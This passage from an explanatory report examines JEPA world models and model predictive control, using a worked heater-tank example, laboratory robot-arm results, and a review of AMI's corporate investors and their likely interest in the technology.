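The search can take a lot of computation. A heater with three settings has only nine possible plans over two steps, but ten settings and ten steps would give ten billion. LeWorldModel and V-JEPA 2 use the cross-entropy method, which draws a batch of random plans, predicts the result of each, keeps the best few and draws a new batch that resembles them. After several rounds, the plans settle on a good one. *LeWAM* (Balestriero, 2026) describes a faster alternative, in which the system also learns to propose promising actions and the world model only has to compare those. This system planned 32 times faster than earlier JEPAs.

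The system then carries out only the beginning of its plan. V-JEPA 2 executes one action, takes a new picture and plans again. Errors accumulate over a plan because each prediction builds on the one before, and a new observation stops them from growing further.

Control engineers call this model predictive control (MPC). Refineries and chemical plants have relied on it for decades, and Maes and colleagues cite a 1978 paper on its use in industrial processes. LeCun traces the idea of a world model to work on optimal control from 1962. He recommends MPC over reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards through trial and error. That is sensible for a factory, where errors could be expensive.

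In conventional MPC, engineers decide which quantities to track and fit equations, often very simple ones, to them. A JEPA would learn both from data. Factories that already use MPC would therefore have little reason to replace a controller that works well. AMI's best chance is with processes that engineers can't easily put into equations, such as welding that has to be judged from camera images.

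Both approaches have trouble looking far ahead. Maes and colleagues list short planning horizons among the limitations of LeWorldModel. LeCun proposes a hierarchy of models, which he illustrates with a trip from New York to Paris. A high-level model plans to get to the airport and then onto a flight, and lower levels plan how to reach the street and find a taxi. H-JEPA, the research system AMI's team released in October, uses such a hierarchy. According to The French Tech Journal, each level predicts further ahead than the one below and passes subgoals down to it.

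### A tank with a slightly wrong model

An invented example with a single temperature is enough to show how the loop works and how it can fail. A tank of water is at 60 °C, and its operator wants it at 70 °C after two steps. The heater has three settings, u = 0, 1 or 2. The model is:

next temperature = current temperature + 4u − 1

Each unit of heating adds 4 degrees, and the tank loses 1 degree to the room at every step. One guardrail says that the water must be no hotter than 65 °C after the first step, perhaps because rapid heating would damage the tank. Another says that it must never go above 72 °C. There are nine possible plans:

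| Heater settings | Predicted after step one | Predicted after step two | Distance from 70 °C | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 59 °C | 58 °C | 12 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 59 °C | 62 °C | 8 | Yes |
| 0, 2 | 59 °C | 66 °C | 4 | Yes |
| 1, 0 | 63 °C | 62 °C | 8 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 63 °C | 66 °C | 4 | Yes |
| 1, 2 | 63 °C | 70 °C | 0 | Yes |
| 2, 0 | 67 °C | 66 °C | 4 | No |
| 2, 1 | 67 °C | 70 °C | 0 | No |
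| 2, 2 | 67 °C | 74 °C | 4 | No |

Two plans, (1, 2) and (2, 1), end at exactly 70 °C, but with (2, 1) the temperature would be too high after the first step. The system therefore chooses (1, 2) and sets the heater to 1.

Now suppose the heater actually adds 5 degrees per unit, more than the model assumes. The tank reaches 60 + 5 − 1 = 64 °C instead of 63. The system measures this and replans the remaining step. It predicts 63 °C for a setting of 0, 67 °C for 1 and 71 °C for 2. Since 71 is closest to 70 and below the limit of 72, the system turns the heater to 2. The tank reaches 64 + 10 − 1 = 73 °C, one degree over the limit.

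Replanning didn't help here. The system started from the correct temperature but used the same wrong model and chose the same action as before.

### Is such a system safe by construction?

In April 2025, when he was still at Meta, LeCun told *Newsweek* that such systems can be given goals and that "by construction, the only thing they can do is accomplish those goals". VentureBeat quoted the remark in an article about AMI and its rivals. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he also said that built-in guardrails will make future AI systems safe by construction.

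An AI agent that only imitates examples can act without predicting what will happen, which LeCun said "might be dangerous", according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). The tank's controller, by contrast, rejected (2, 1) before it turned on the heater, and an engineer can see exactly why. *Safety Implications of LeCun's path to machine intelligence*, an essay on his earlier proposals, argues that explicit planning should make such systems much easier to interpret if people can understand what the model's internal numbers mean. People can understand a single temperature, but interpreting 192 unnamed numbers would take a lot of work.

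The tank still overheated, although no part of the controller malfunctioned, because a limit on a predicted result is only as reliable as the prediction. The controller searched every plan and stayed within every guardrail, but it checked the temperature guardrail against a predicted 71 °C, and the actual temperature was 73 °C.

The search can make this worse. It looks for the plan with the best predicted result, so it will tend to favour plans whose results the model overestimates. If a model makes small errors in both directions across thousands of candidate plans, some harmful plans will look safe, and a few of those may look better than all the others.

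A limit on actions is more dependable. The tank's heater can't go above 2, however wrong the model is. Assran and colleagues capped each movement of their robot's hand at about 13 centimetres because larger movements were unusual in the training data, and this kept the model closer to situations it had learned about. But action limits aren't enough on their own, because a heater setting of 2 is safe when the tank is at 50 °C and too high when it is at 64 °C.

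LeCun's diagrams show guardrails as costs, which the planner weighs along with the cost of missing the goal, so a plan that breaks a guardrail can still score best. Suppose the operator asks for 74 °C by mistake, and each degree over a limit costs half as much as each degree away from the target. The plan (2, 2) would hit 74 exactly but exceed each limit by 2 degrees, for a total cost of 2. The plan (1, 2) would respect both limits but miss the target by 4 degrees, for a cost of 4. The planner would therefore select (2, 2) and break the limits. Engineers can prevent this by making the cost of a violation extremely high or by rejecting such plans outright. They then have to decide what the system should do if every available plan breaks a limit.

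Even with a perfect model, the system would only pursue the goal it was given, within the guardrails it was given. If the thermometer is at the top of the tank and the heater is at the bottom, the water near the heater could boil while the thermometer still read 70 °C, and the system would have accomplished its goal, as LeCun promised it would.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raised a more ambitious version of this objection in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He was responding to LeCun's 2022 plan for an autonomous machine, which Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes as six connected modules. One of them, the cost module, contains the machine's basic drives. Byrnes argues that the design can lead to controllable AI only if someone solves a hard problem in specifying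 those drives, and that nobody has. The problem would matter a great deal for the "fairly universal" systems that LeCun hopes to have in three to five years, but it matters less for a tank, where a good engineer can list most of what could go wrong.

Writing with Manyika, LeCun responds to the problem of wrong predictions by saying that a system should be able to predict how reliable its predictions are and correct its model when they are wrong. In the tank, there was a warning before any harm was done, when the water reached 64 °C instead of the predicted 63 °C. If the system had concluded that the heater adds 5 degrees per unit, it would have predicted 73 °C for a setting of 2 and rejected it. It would have chosen 1 instead, and the tank would have reached 68 °C.

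But one wrong prediction can have several explanations. The extra degree could also have meant that the tank wasn't losing any heat to the room. A system that drew this conclusion would have predicted 68 °C for a setting of 1 and 72 °C for a setting of 2. Both are within the limit and equally far from 70, so it might still have chosen 2 and overheated the tank.

Knowing how reliable the predictions are would help more. If engineers knew that a one-step prediction was never wrong by more than 2 degrees, they could have the system plan for a limit of 70 °C instead of 72. It would then reject the setting with a predicted temperature of 71, and would finish safely at 68, a little below the target. But such a bound is hard to establish for a neural network, especially in conditions that were rare in its training data.

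LeWorldModel's planner doesn't correct the model as it goes, but the model's prediction error could be used to trigger an alarm. Maes and colleagues found that this error jumped when an object in a simulation suddenly moved to a random place, but did not rise significantly when an object changed colour. A plant could stop and call an operator after such a jump. That works if the first bad prediction is harmless, as it was in the tank.

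In the same conversation, LeCun suggested that a system should try actions whose results it can't predict and learn from what happens. He compared this to babies dropping toys from a highchair, which teaches them about gravity. A furnace operator would want the system to run such experiments away from the working furnace.

The most convincing part of LeCun's case is his comparison with aeroplanes, which Digital Watch summarises as safety through careful engineering and regulation. Testing, backup systems and accident investigation make aeroplanes safe, even though their design cannot rule out accidents. JEPA-based planning would be valuable because it would give engineers a clear place to state goals and limits, but a well-built tank would still have a separate switch that cut the power at, say, 75 °C, whatever the model predicted.

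### What an aircraft engine would require

LeCun's industrial example is an aircraft engine. He told *WIRED*, in the interview that Slashdot excerpted, that AMI could model one and help its manufacturer make it more efficient, reduce its emissions or ensure its reliability. In his slides, he says that a modern turbofan has more than 1,000 sensors and that a hierarchy of JEPA models could learn to predict the engine's behavior from data.

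He hasn't said how this would work. Each of the goals he mentioned would probably need different data and a different set of actions:

| Goal | Data | Actions | Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use less fuel for the thrust the pilot wants | Fuel flow, shaft speeds, temperatures, pressures, altitude and airspeed | Change the fuel flow, the angle of adjustable vanes or the amount of air that valves release | Maximum turbine temperature and shaft speed; stable airflow |
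| Produce less nitrogen oxide | The same readings, plus exhaust measurements from a test stand | Change how much fuel goes to each part of the burner | A stable flame; enough thrust |
| Avoid failures | Records of many flights, inspections and repairs | Wash the compressor, replace a part or use less thrust at take-off | Approved service life of each part |

These goals can conflict. Hotter combustion can save fuel, for example, but it tends to produce more nitrogen oxide and wear out the turbine sooner. A planner would need a single measure that combined them:

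cost = fuel + α × emissions + β × wear

The model can predict fuel use, emissions and wear, but it can't determine what α and β should be. The manufacturer has to choose them based on money, regulation and risk, and a different choice would change the "best" way to run the same engine.

Even with many sensors, useful training data would be hard to get. A world model needs examples of what happens after many different actions, but airlines run their engines within a narrow, safe range. Thousands of hours of normal cruising contain little information about what would happen at an unusual vane angle. Serious failures are even rarer, so the model would have few examples of them to learn from.

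The records could also mislead a model about cause and effect. Mechanics inspect an engine more often when they already suspect a fault. If the data leave out the reason for their suspicion, a model could learn that inspections come before failures and recommend fewer inspections. An action-conditioned model has to predict what an action would change, and it can't always learn that from records that omit why people acted.

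Slow planning would limit what the system could do in flight. An engine's controller adjusts the fuel many times a second, while LeWorldModel takes most of a second to make one plan, on a much simpler task. A JEPA-based system could instead choose targets every few minutes and leave the existing controller to meet them. Aviation regulators would still have to approve it. Speed matters less for maintenance, since the system could take all night to decide whether an engine needs a new part. But that decision depends on slow wear, which the pilot's controls barely affect from one minute to the next, and a JEPA trained on short recordings could easily leave that wear out of its representation.

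The easiest place to start would be the manufacturer's test stand, where engineers can vary the settings, measure the exhaust and shut the engine down if a prediction is wrong. The model could suggest settings to try, and each test would show how accurate the model's predictions were before anyone relied on them in flight.

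## How well do JEPA models control real machines so far?

JEPA models have controlled real robot arms, but only in laboratories and on short tasks such as moving a cup across a table. Meta and university researchers did most of this work. H-JEPA, the planning system AMI's team released in October 2026, has run only in simulators and on recorded video.

### V-JEPA 2 in two laboratories

The most informative experiment is still the one Meta published in June 2025. Assran and colleagues used V-JEPA 2 to control Franka Panda arms, a common research robot, in two laboratories. They had trained its action-conditioned predictor on about 23,000 recordings, including some failures, of people operating the same type of arm by remote control. The recordings came from DROID, a public dataset, and none were made in either laboratory. The model had no practice on the test tasks.

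Each robot saw the table through one low-resolution camera and received its goal as a photograph of the finished job. The researchers made ten attempts at each task in each laboratory. For comparison, they ran Octo, a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which goes directly from images and a goal to movements without predicting their results. They had first trained Octo further on all of DROID. The average success rates were:

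| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Move the empty hand to a target position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 65% | 10% |

V-JEPA 2 did at least as well as Octo on every task. Its main weakness was gripping objects. To pick up the cup, the robot usually had to put one finger inside and grip the rim, and a slightly inaccurate movement missed it. The box offered more places to grip, but the robot had to open its fingers wide enough to fit around it.

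Oddly, the robot did better at picking up a box and placing it than at just grasping it. For the longer task, the researchers gave it extra help in the form of three photographs: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. That help can't fully explain the difference, because the first photograph shows only the grasp. Chance may have played a part, since each percentage in the table comes from only 20 attempts. If a robot succeeds in 16 of 20 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 56% to 94%.

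V-JEPA 2 worked in two new rooms without any data from either, which is encouraging for AMI because its business depends on adapting one model to many customers cheaply. But both rooms had the type of arm the model was trained on, and the researchers tried several camera positions by hand before they found one that worked well. Camera position matters because the model has to work out from the picture which way a command will move the arm, and the robot's base is often out of view. A factory could avoid much of this problem by fixing the camera in place and measuring its position.

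Photographs also can't express most goals in process control. Assran and colleagues suggest that future versions should accept goals in words.

### Planning time and the comparison with Cosmos

V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to choose each action on a single Nvidia RTX 4090, a graphics card for gaming PCs. Picking up and placing an object, such as a cup, took 18 actions, so planning alone took 288 seconds, or almost five minutes.

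The researchers ran the same test with Cosmos, Nvidia's video-generating world model, which they had also trained further on DROID. It took four minutes per action, or 72 minutes for the whole task. In the laboratory where they compared the two, the success rates were:

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Cosmos |
|---|---|---|
| Move the empty hand to a target position | 100% | 80% |
| Grasp a cup | 60% | 0% |
| Grasp a box | 20% | 20% |
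| Pick up a cup and place it elsewhere | 80% | 0% |
| Pick up a box and place it elsewhere | 50% | 0% |

The difference in speed is even larger than the times suggest. Both systems looked one action ahead and refined their choice over ten rounds, but Cosmos compared 80 candidate actions in each round and V-JEPA 2 compared 800. The time per candidate was therefore:

Cosmos: 240 seconds / (80 × 10) = 0.3 seconds

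V-JEPA 2: 16 seconds / (800 × 10) = 0.002 seconds

That makes V-JEPA 2 about 150 times faster per candidate. This is good evidence for LeCun's argument that planning by predicting pixels is wasteful, but weaker evidence that generative models can't control robots. Cosmos had far fewer candidates to choose from, and a competitor had adapted it. Assran and colleagues tried to improve its performance, but as far as they knew, nobody had reported using Cosmos to control a robot before.

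### Longer tasks from a single photograph

The researchers did some of the planning for the robot by supplying three photographs. With only a picture of the cup in its new place, the robot has to work out that it should first move to the cup, which may take it away from the destination, and close its fingers. A system that plans only one action ahead can't detect the benefit of those steps. Planning further ahead would help, but errors accumulate and the search grows.

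*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (April 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, tackles this with the kind of hierarchy he proposes for long plans. The researchers again used a Franka arm and trained on about 130 hours of robot recordings. From a single photograph, the robot picked up and placed a cup in 70% of attempts and a box in 60%, nearly as well as V-JEPA 2 had done with three photographs. It could also open and close drawers. Planners without the hierarchy failed at tasks of this kind.

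Another possible solution is to make the model bigger. For *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained eight models, from 22 million to 8 billion parameters, on 6,692 hours of recordings from 12 types of robot, including the robots' actions. That is more than 100 times as much of this data as V-JEPA 2 had. The team encoded the images with V-JEPA 2.1, a newer version of Meta's encoder, because the models hadn't improved predictably with size when they used V-JEPA 2.

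The researchers then tested all eight on a real Franka arm with two cameras and a single photograph of the goal. They compared them with π0-FAST and π0.5, two VLA models from the startup Physical Intelligence:

| Model | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA, 22 million parameters | 30% | 2% | 17% |
| RoboJEPA, 2 billion | 43% | 40% | 31% |
| RoboJEPA, 8 billion | 67% | 50% | 27% |
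| π0-FAST | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 | 5% | 0% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues report 30 attempts per task for each RoboJEPA model. That can't be right for lifting, since even one success in 30 would be 3%. The lifting results would fit 50 attempts, but either number is a small sample.

Larger models were clearly better at gripping. The smaller ones often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object, and they rarely recovered from a bad approach. But the largest model did no better than the 2-billion-parameter one at picking and placing, the task closest to factory work. π0.5 succeeded at that task about twice as often as either.

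The comparison with the VLA models isn't quite fair to either side, because the VLA models received written instructions instead of a photograph and had extra training on DROID. The researchers suspect these models did badly at lifting because the word "lift" is rare in that dataset. A customer who mainly wanted to move objects would still have chosen π0.5.

RoboJEPA's 27% is also well below the 60% to 70% that the hierarchical planner achieved from one photograph. The objects and equipment differed, so the comparison is weak evidence, but it suggests that a hierarchy may matter more than a bigger model for longer tasks.

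Each time RoboJEPA planned, it compared 4,096 candidate plans per round for at least ten rounds, looking five steps ahead. This took at least 204,800 predictions (4,096 × 10 × 5) for two actions. The team connected the robot to a cluster of GPUs to cut the wait to several seconds, which they acknowledge is "not real-time". They also simplified the problem by not letting the robot turn its wrist, though it could move its hand in any direction and open or close the gripper.

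### What does more computing power buy?

Zholus and colleagues also measured how the models' prediction errors fell as they spent more computing on training. If C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, the lowest error on recordings from unfamiliar scenes followed this formula:

error = 0.218 + A × C^(α − γ ln C)

The fitted values for real-robot recordings were A = 7.96 × 10^−19, α = 1.91 and γ = 0.02308. A formula of this type, fitted only to models of up to 2 billion parameters, closely predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Any company in the field, including AMI, can use such a formula to estimate how well a large model will perform before paying to train it.

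According to the formula, the error falls from about 0.31 for the smallest training run to about 0.22 for the largest, but more computing can't bring it below 0.218, a limit the largest models have nearly reached. Training the models to predict further ahead lowered this limit, but the researchers expect that further progress will also need more varied recordings. AMI therefore can't solve the problem by spending its $1.03 billion on computing alone.

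In simulated kitchens, more computing did bring new abilities, in a fairly clear order. Models could move an empty hand to a target after about 10^20 operations, and do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10^20. They began to steer around an obstacle at about 10^21. No model could push an object towards a target until about 10^22, a hundred times more than the first ability needed, and the object only had to move towards the target for the push to count as a success.

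### How much of this is AMI's work?

RoboJEPA is Meta's work, although The French Tech Journal presented it and H-JEPA, which came out the same week, as part of AMI's research. All but one of RoboJEPA's authors list Meta's laboratory FAIR as their affiliation, and none lists AMI. V-JEPA 2 was also a Meta project, and LeWorldModel came from universities and a Samsung laboratory, but Leiphone's *AMI Labs 冯雁：AI 迈向现实世界，世界模型不可或缺*, a report on a talk Pascale Fung gave in July 2026, credits both to her and LeCun's team.

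AMI can still claim expertise in JEPA models, since LeCun and Rabbat were among the leaders of V-JEPA 2 and LeCun co-wrote LeWorldModel. But some of the people who know how to run these models on physical robots are still at Meta, including Mahmoud Assran, who was first author on V-JEPA 2 and one of the last authors on RoboJEPA. Meta has also released RoboJEPA's trained models and the code for running them on robots, so AMI's competitors can study them too.

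LeWorldModel, released in March 2026, has not controlled a physical machine. Maes and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks against two other JEPA world models: PLDM, which also learns its own representation, and DINO-WM, which uses an existing image encoder. LeWorldModel did better than both at pushing a T-shaped block into position and at moving a two-jointed arm. Its success rate on the block task was 18 percentage points higher than PLDM's. DINO-WM was slightly better at moving a cube with a simulated robot arm, and both other models were better at finding a path between two rooms.

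LeWorldModel's results are mixed, but it achieved them with 15 million parameters and a few hours of training on one GPU. A factory could afford to retrain a model of that size whenever it changed its equipment.

H-JEPA stacks further levels on top of LeWorldModel. In *H-JEPA*, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) tested it on four simulated tasks. The most striking result came from a maze that a four-legged "ant" has to walk through. LeWorldModel alone reached the goal in 18% of attempts, while a three-level H-JEPA reached it in 73% with less computing. Adding a fourth level reduced success to 63%.

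Much of the difficulty comes from the ant's legs. LeWorldModel's representation includes their exact pose, so two pictures of the ant in the same place can have very different representations. Until the ant is close to its goal, the predicted distance to the goal hardly changes, so the planner can't measure its progress. H-JEPA's upper levels predict further ahead, where the pose of the legs is unpredictable, so they drop the pose and keep the ant's position in the maze.

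To test how much this better measure of distance contributed by itself, Zhang and colleagues used the top level only to measure distance and planned without subgoals. The ant succeeded in 22% of attempts, so most of the improvement needed the full hierarchy. The separate representations also mattered, since a version whose levels shared one representation, like the hierarchical planner from April, reached only a little over half of H-JEPA's success rate.

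H-JEPA didn't do better on every task. A three-level version did badly at pushing the T-shaped block, probably because the recordings were too short to provide enough training examples. The upper levels also dropped little detail in object-handling tasks, where everything in the scene changes at a similar speed. Process control might suit the method better, since a valve can move in seconds while a furnace's temperature drifts over hours, but nobody on the team has reported trying it.

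The closest the team came to a real robot was to plan movements for recorded scenes from DROID and compare them with what the human operator had done. The score was:

fidelity = (D0 − D) / D0

Fidelity is 1 − D/D0, where D is the distance between the planned path and the operator's, and D0 is that distance if the arm doesn't move at all. If D0 is 30 centimetres and D is 12, the fidelity is 60%. Two levels scored higher than one. But a planned path that resembles a person's may still miss the rim of a cup, and the system never had to react to the results of its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues name a test on a physical robot as a next step.

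### Why are the models brittle?

Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described two preprints from late May as AMI's "sharpest technical test yet". One was a mathematical proof, and the other was a benchmark that, according to Tech Times, showed that current world models still fail when conditions change.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero posted a proof on 25 May. The newsletter article *TECH-EXTRA* explains that, according to the proof, a leading way of training world models is guaranteed to recover the true structure of what it observes only under one condition. Miller (2026) writes in *LeJEPA* that this condition requires the hidden quantities behind the data to follow a bell curve and change over time in a consistent way.

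Small variations in a room's temperature might satisfy that condition, but a valve that is either open or shut doesn't, and neither does a pump with two speeds. A JEPA may still learn to represent the valve and pump well, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that it will. Tech Times called the preprints the first rigorous public signal of whether AMI's science was on track. However, the success rates on the Franka arms were already more informative to a prospective customer than a theorem about idealised data.

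Several later experiments show in more detail how JEPA models fail, and the one most relevant to AMI's plans comes from its own work on H-JEPA. When Zhang and colleagues first trained a model on DROID with only the usual prediction loss and SIGReg, its planning score was zero. The encoder had learned to recognise the room and ignore the robot, because the recordings come from many different rooms and each room stays the same from one moment to the next, which makes it very easy to predict.

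They fixed this with a training task like the one Toso and colleagues used, in which the model predicts the action taken between two frames.

A single factory with fixed cameras might never have this problem, since its background hardly varies. In the simulated cube task, where the scene also stays much the same, the model didn't need the extra task. But AMI wants to train a universal model on data from many companies' sites, and such a model could learn to identify the factory more easily than what the machines are doing.

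Even within one scene, an encoder can omit physical quantities that planning requires, although SIGReg prevents collapse. *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models* (2026) calls this "physical representation laziness". Training the model to output those quantities directly made planning more successful, especially when data were scarce. It also let the planner use explicit physical rules, which is a small step towards the guardrails AMI promises. Industrial companies could probably supply the training signals, because they already measure many temperatures, pressures and positions.

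The representation can also contain the right information and still lead the planner to a poor choice. According to Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models*, a planner chooses whichever predicted result is closest to the goal in the representation, which may not be the closest in reality. A part that is in the right place but upside down might seem closer than one that is correctly oriented and a centimetre away. The researchers, from Boston University and the software company Unity, changed LeWorldModel's training to make these distances more meaningful, and it then succeeded more often at handling objects and at navigation.

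*WARP-JEPA* (November 2026) describes how a planner that improves its plan in small steps can get stuck on a poor one or drift into situations the model wasn't trained on. In a hierarchical planner, if this happens at the top level, every level below pursues the wrong subgoal.

According to Leiphone, Fung said in her July talk that JEPA models are much more robust than generative ones to noise and to gradual changes in their surroundings. She also showed results from IntPhys 2, a test of whether a model can recognise physically impossible events in videos. JEPA models did better than general-purpose models but worse than people, who were nearly perfect. JEPA models may be more robust than generative ones, but that doesn't make them robust enough to control machines in a factory. V-JEPA 2 is sensitive to the position of its camera, which would be unacceptable on a production line, where someone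 will eventually bump into the camera.

### How far is this from running a factory?

None of these experiments used sensor readings from an industrial plant or controlled an industrial process. The French Tech Journal's October survey of research linked to AMI covers robotics, driving and finance, but mentions no such test. The finance paper may be the nearest equivalent, since prices, like sensor readings, are noisy sequences of numbers, though predicting prices is very different from controlling a furnace. LeCun's examples of jet engines, steelworks and chemical plants therefore rest on an argument about the method, not on published results.

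V-JEPA 2 needs 288 seconds of planning per object, so a robot arm using it around the clock could attempt to move 300 cups a day, ignoring the time the arm needs to move. At its success rate of 80%, it would fail about 60 times. A production line that handles one part every ten seconds moves 8,640 a day. Even if a robot on that line succeeded 99.9% of the time, a worker would have to deal with eight or nine failures daily.

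Speed is an easier problem to solve than reliability. RoboJEPA has already cut planning time to several seconds, although on a GPU cluster, and LeWorldModel plans in under a second on simpler tasks. Reliability will take longer, partly because it is slow to measure. To show with 95% confidence that a robot fails less than once in 1,000 attempts, engineers would need about 3,000 successes in a row. V-JEPA 2 succeeded in all 20 attempts at moving a robot's empty hand to a target, which is still consistent with a true failure rate of up to 14%.

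The laboratory trials were also short. RoboJEPA had 20 steps per attempt, and the arm returned to its starting position before the next one. A factory robot has to continue from wherever its last mistake left it, perhaps with a part jammed under the gripper. A chemical plant may run for months without stopping while its sensors drift and deposits build up in its pipes. A model that predicts well for 20 steps could gradually lose accuracy under those conditions, and these experiments would not have shown it.

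The researchers compared V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA with other AI models, not with the equipment factories already use. A conventionally programmed arm can move identical parts all day with very few failures. A JEPA would have to do something that arm can't, such as handle unfamiliar parts without new programming. V-JEPA 2's success in two unfamiliar laboratories suggests this is possible. A manufacturer would want to see it work with its own parts, for weeks at a time, and at a lower total cost than paying an engineer to reprogram the arm.

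## What do Toyota, Samsung and Nvidia gain, and what does AMI gain from them?

Toyota and Samsung could offer AMI weeks of work on a real production line, which laboratories can't. Both are strategic investors, meaning companies that buy a stake partly for access to technology, customers or suppliers. In return, they get an early look at a method that might improve their factories and products. Nvidia's position is more complicated because it sells the chips that world models run on and also gives away its own world model.

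As of early December 2026, none of the three appeared to have announced a contract or a pilot (a small trial on a customer's own equipment) with AMI.

### How much of AMI did they buy?

AMI probably gains very little from Toyota, Samsung and Nvidia, and they probably gain very little from it. The launch announcement that Cathay Capital posted names Toyota Ventures, Nvidia and Samsung among the backers but doesn't say how much each invested. The only investor it quotes is Cathay's chief executive.

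One smaller investor did publish a figure. SBVA, a venture capital firm in Seoul that used to be SoftBank Ventures Asia, put in €30 million, according to its press release, SBVA (2026). With AMI worth about €3 billion before the round and €890 million of new money, that would buy:

€30 million / (€3,000 million + €890 million) = 0.8%

A strategic investor that paid three times as much would still own only slightly more than 2% of AMI. The French Tech Journal's *Investor & Team Explorer*, a directory of people and companies linked to AMI, lists 11 corporate and institutional investors, 22 venture capital firms and 38 individuals. It lists Dana Settle of Greycroft, one of the lead investors, as an AMI board member, but mentions no board seat for Toyota, Samsung or Nvidia.

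Access to AMI's technology is a likelier motive than control or profit, at least for the parent companies. Stakes of this size wouldn't let Toyota, Samsung or Nvidia direct AMI's work, and they would add little to the companies' earnings. If AMI's value rose tenfold from $4.5 billion, a 1% stake would gain about $400 million, while each of these companies earns tens of billions of dollars a year.

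*Yann LeCun’s AMI Raises $1BN Seed Round*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum Group, argues that Toyota Ventures and Samsung "point toward industrial and device applications" and calls the group of investors "carefully constructed". AMI may have chosen some of them carefully. But it raised about twice what it had originally sought, and its backers also include an advertising group and the holding company behind the fashion group Kering, so plenty of investors may simply have wanted a stake.

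### Toyota

Toyota Ventures, the carmaker's early-stage venture capital arm in California, invested in AMI. Global Finance's *Ex-Meta Chief AI Scientist Launches Startup*, like many articles, lists the investor as "Toyota".

Toyota has two investment arms besides Toyota Ventures (Toyota, 2025). Woven Capital backs more mature companies. Toyota Invention Partners, which opened in October 2025 with 100 billion yen (about $670 million), looks for companies that fit Toyota's own business priorities and offers them access to its staff and manufacturing expertise. Toyota Ventures invests more broadly, in everything from AI to hydrogen and space. An investment in AMI by Toyota Invention Partners would therefore be a much stronger sign than one by Toyota Ventures that Toyota wanted the technology for itself.

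Toyota Ventures writes in *We are Explorers Seeking Disruptors and Innovators* that "financial returns must precede strategic value". AMI is one of more than 80 companies in the portfolio shown there. Another is Decart, a Tel Aviv company that also builds world models. Decart's models generate video fast enough to respond to a user frame by frame, and Goldman mentions virtual clothes fitting and live streaming among their uses, so Decart and AMI aren't after the same customers yet. Toyota Ventures has invested in both kinds of world model, which is sensible for a fund, but AMI can learn little from that about what Toyota's engineers prefer.

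The firm has good connections to those engineers. Two of its coordinators came from Toyota Motor, and their job includes building relationships between the portfolio companies and Toyota. Carlo Cruz, a corporate engagement director, worked as a paint shop engineer at Toyota's North American manufacturing business and later led its Future Factory team. He would be a good person for AMI to ask which part of a car plant most needs a world model.

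These introductions sometimes lead to collaboration. Frank Reig, chief executive of the electric vehicle company Revel, said in a Toyota press release that Toyota Ventures had introduced his company to internal teams that could help it. Toyota Ventures also lists a news article about Joby Aviation, a developer of electric air taxis, subtitled "From Investment to Strategic Manufacturing Collaboration". AMI would like to follow Joby's example, but Joby is one of more than 80 companies in the Toyota Ventures portfolio.

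Toyota's most obvious use for a world model is in its factories, for processes that are hard to describe in equations, such as painting and welding, and for robots that handle parts. Toyota could also supply AMI with a lot of data. If a plant had 100 cameras filming its robots for 16 hours a day, it would record 1,600 hours of video daily. In five days it would have more than the 6,692 hours of recordings that Meta's researchers used for RoboJEPA.

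Most of that video would be repetitive, though, because a welding robot makes the same movements on every car. The most valuable data would come from engineers who deliberately varied the robot's speed or angle and recorded the results. Running those tests would be a bigger favour to ask of a plant manager than sharing existing video.

Toyota is already buying robots from other companies. Its Canadian manufacturing business is taking humanoid robots from Agility, according to Semafor, which reports an earlier claim by Agility's chief executive that such robots pay for themselves in less than two years compared with a worker who costs $30 an hour. For one worker on one shift, that comes to:

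$30 × 2,000 hours × 2 years = $120,000

If the claim is right, a robot that replaces one such worker can cost no more than about $120,000, including installation and maintenance. AMI would supply only the software, so it would have to share that sum with the robot's maker.

**Vehicles.** LeCun has talked about cars that can drive anywhere. Toyota's subsidiary Woven by Toyota develops driver assistance and automated driving, as well as the software platform Arene. It also runs Woven City, which Toyota calls a "mobility test course". That would be a convenient place to test an unfinished system.

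But AMI would be coming late to Toyota's work on self-driving cars. *Toyota's AI Strategy for Electric Mobility 2025-2026*, a market summary by the vendor Enki AI, says Toyota is working with Waymo on self-driving cars that people could own, and with the Chinese company Pony.ai on mass-produced robotaxis. *From Words to Worlds* (Shimel, 2026), a trade report, lists Waymo among the companies building world models. Toyota may therefore get a world model for its cars from Waymo, which already runs a driverless taxi service.

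**Robots.** AMI's strongest competition within Toyota is the Toyota Research Institute (TRI), which develops what it calls large behavior models. Like the VLA models in the robot-arm tests, these learn from demonstrations to turn what a robot sees into movements. In August 2025, TRI and the robot maker Boston Dynamics showed one controlling the humanoid robot Atlas as it walked and handled objects in one long sequence (Toyota Research Institute, 2025). Atlas unpacked parts from a crate, sorted them, and kept working when someone moved the crate or partly closed it, according to Toyota UK's *AI-powered robot developed by Boston Dynamics and Toyota Research Institute* (2025).

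The developers released this video, so it doesn't show how often the robot failed, but the task was much closer to factory work than moving a cup across a table.

TRI has also been reducing the amount of teaching its robots need. According to a July 2025 headline in Robotics and Automation News, a new method requires "80 percent less data". V-JEPA 2 needed no demonstrations for its test tasks, only a photograph of the goal, so AMI could still have something to offer. The two methods might also work together, with TRI's model proposing several movements and AMI's predicting the result of each, much as the planner in LeWAM compares actions suggested by another part of the system.

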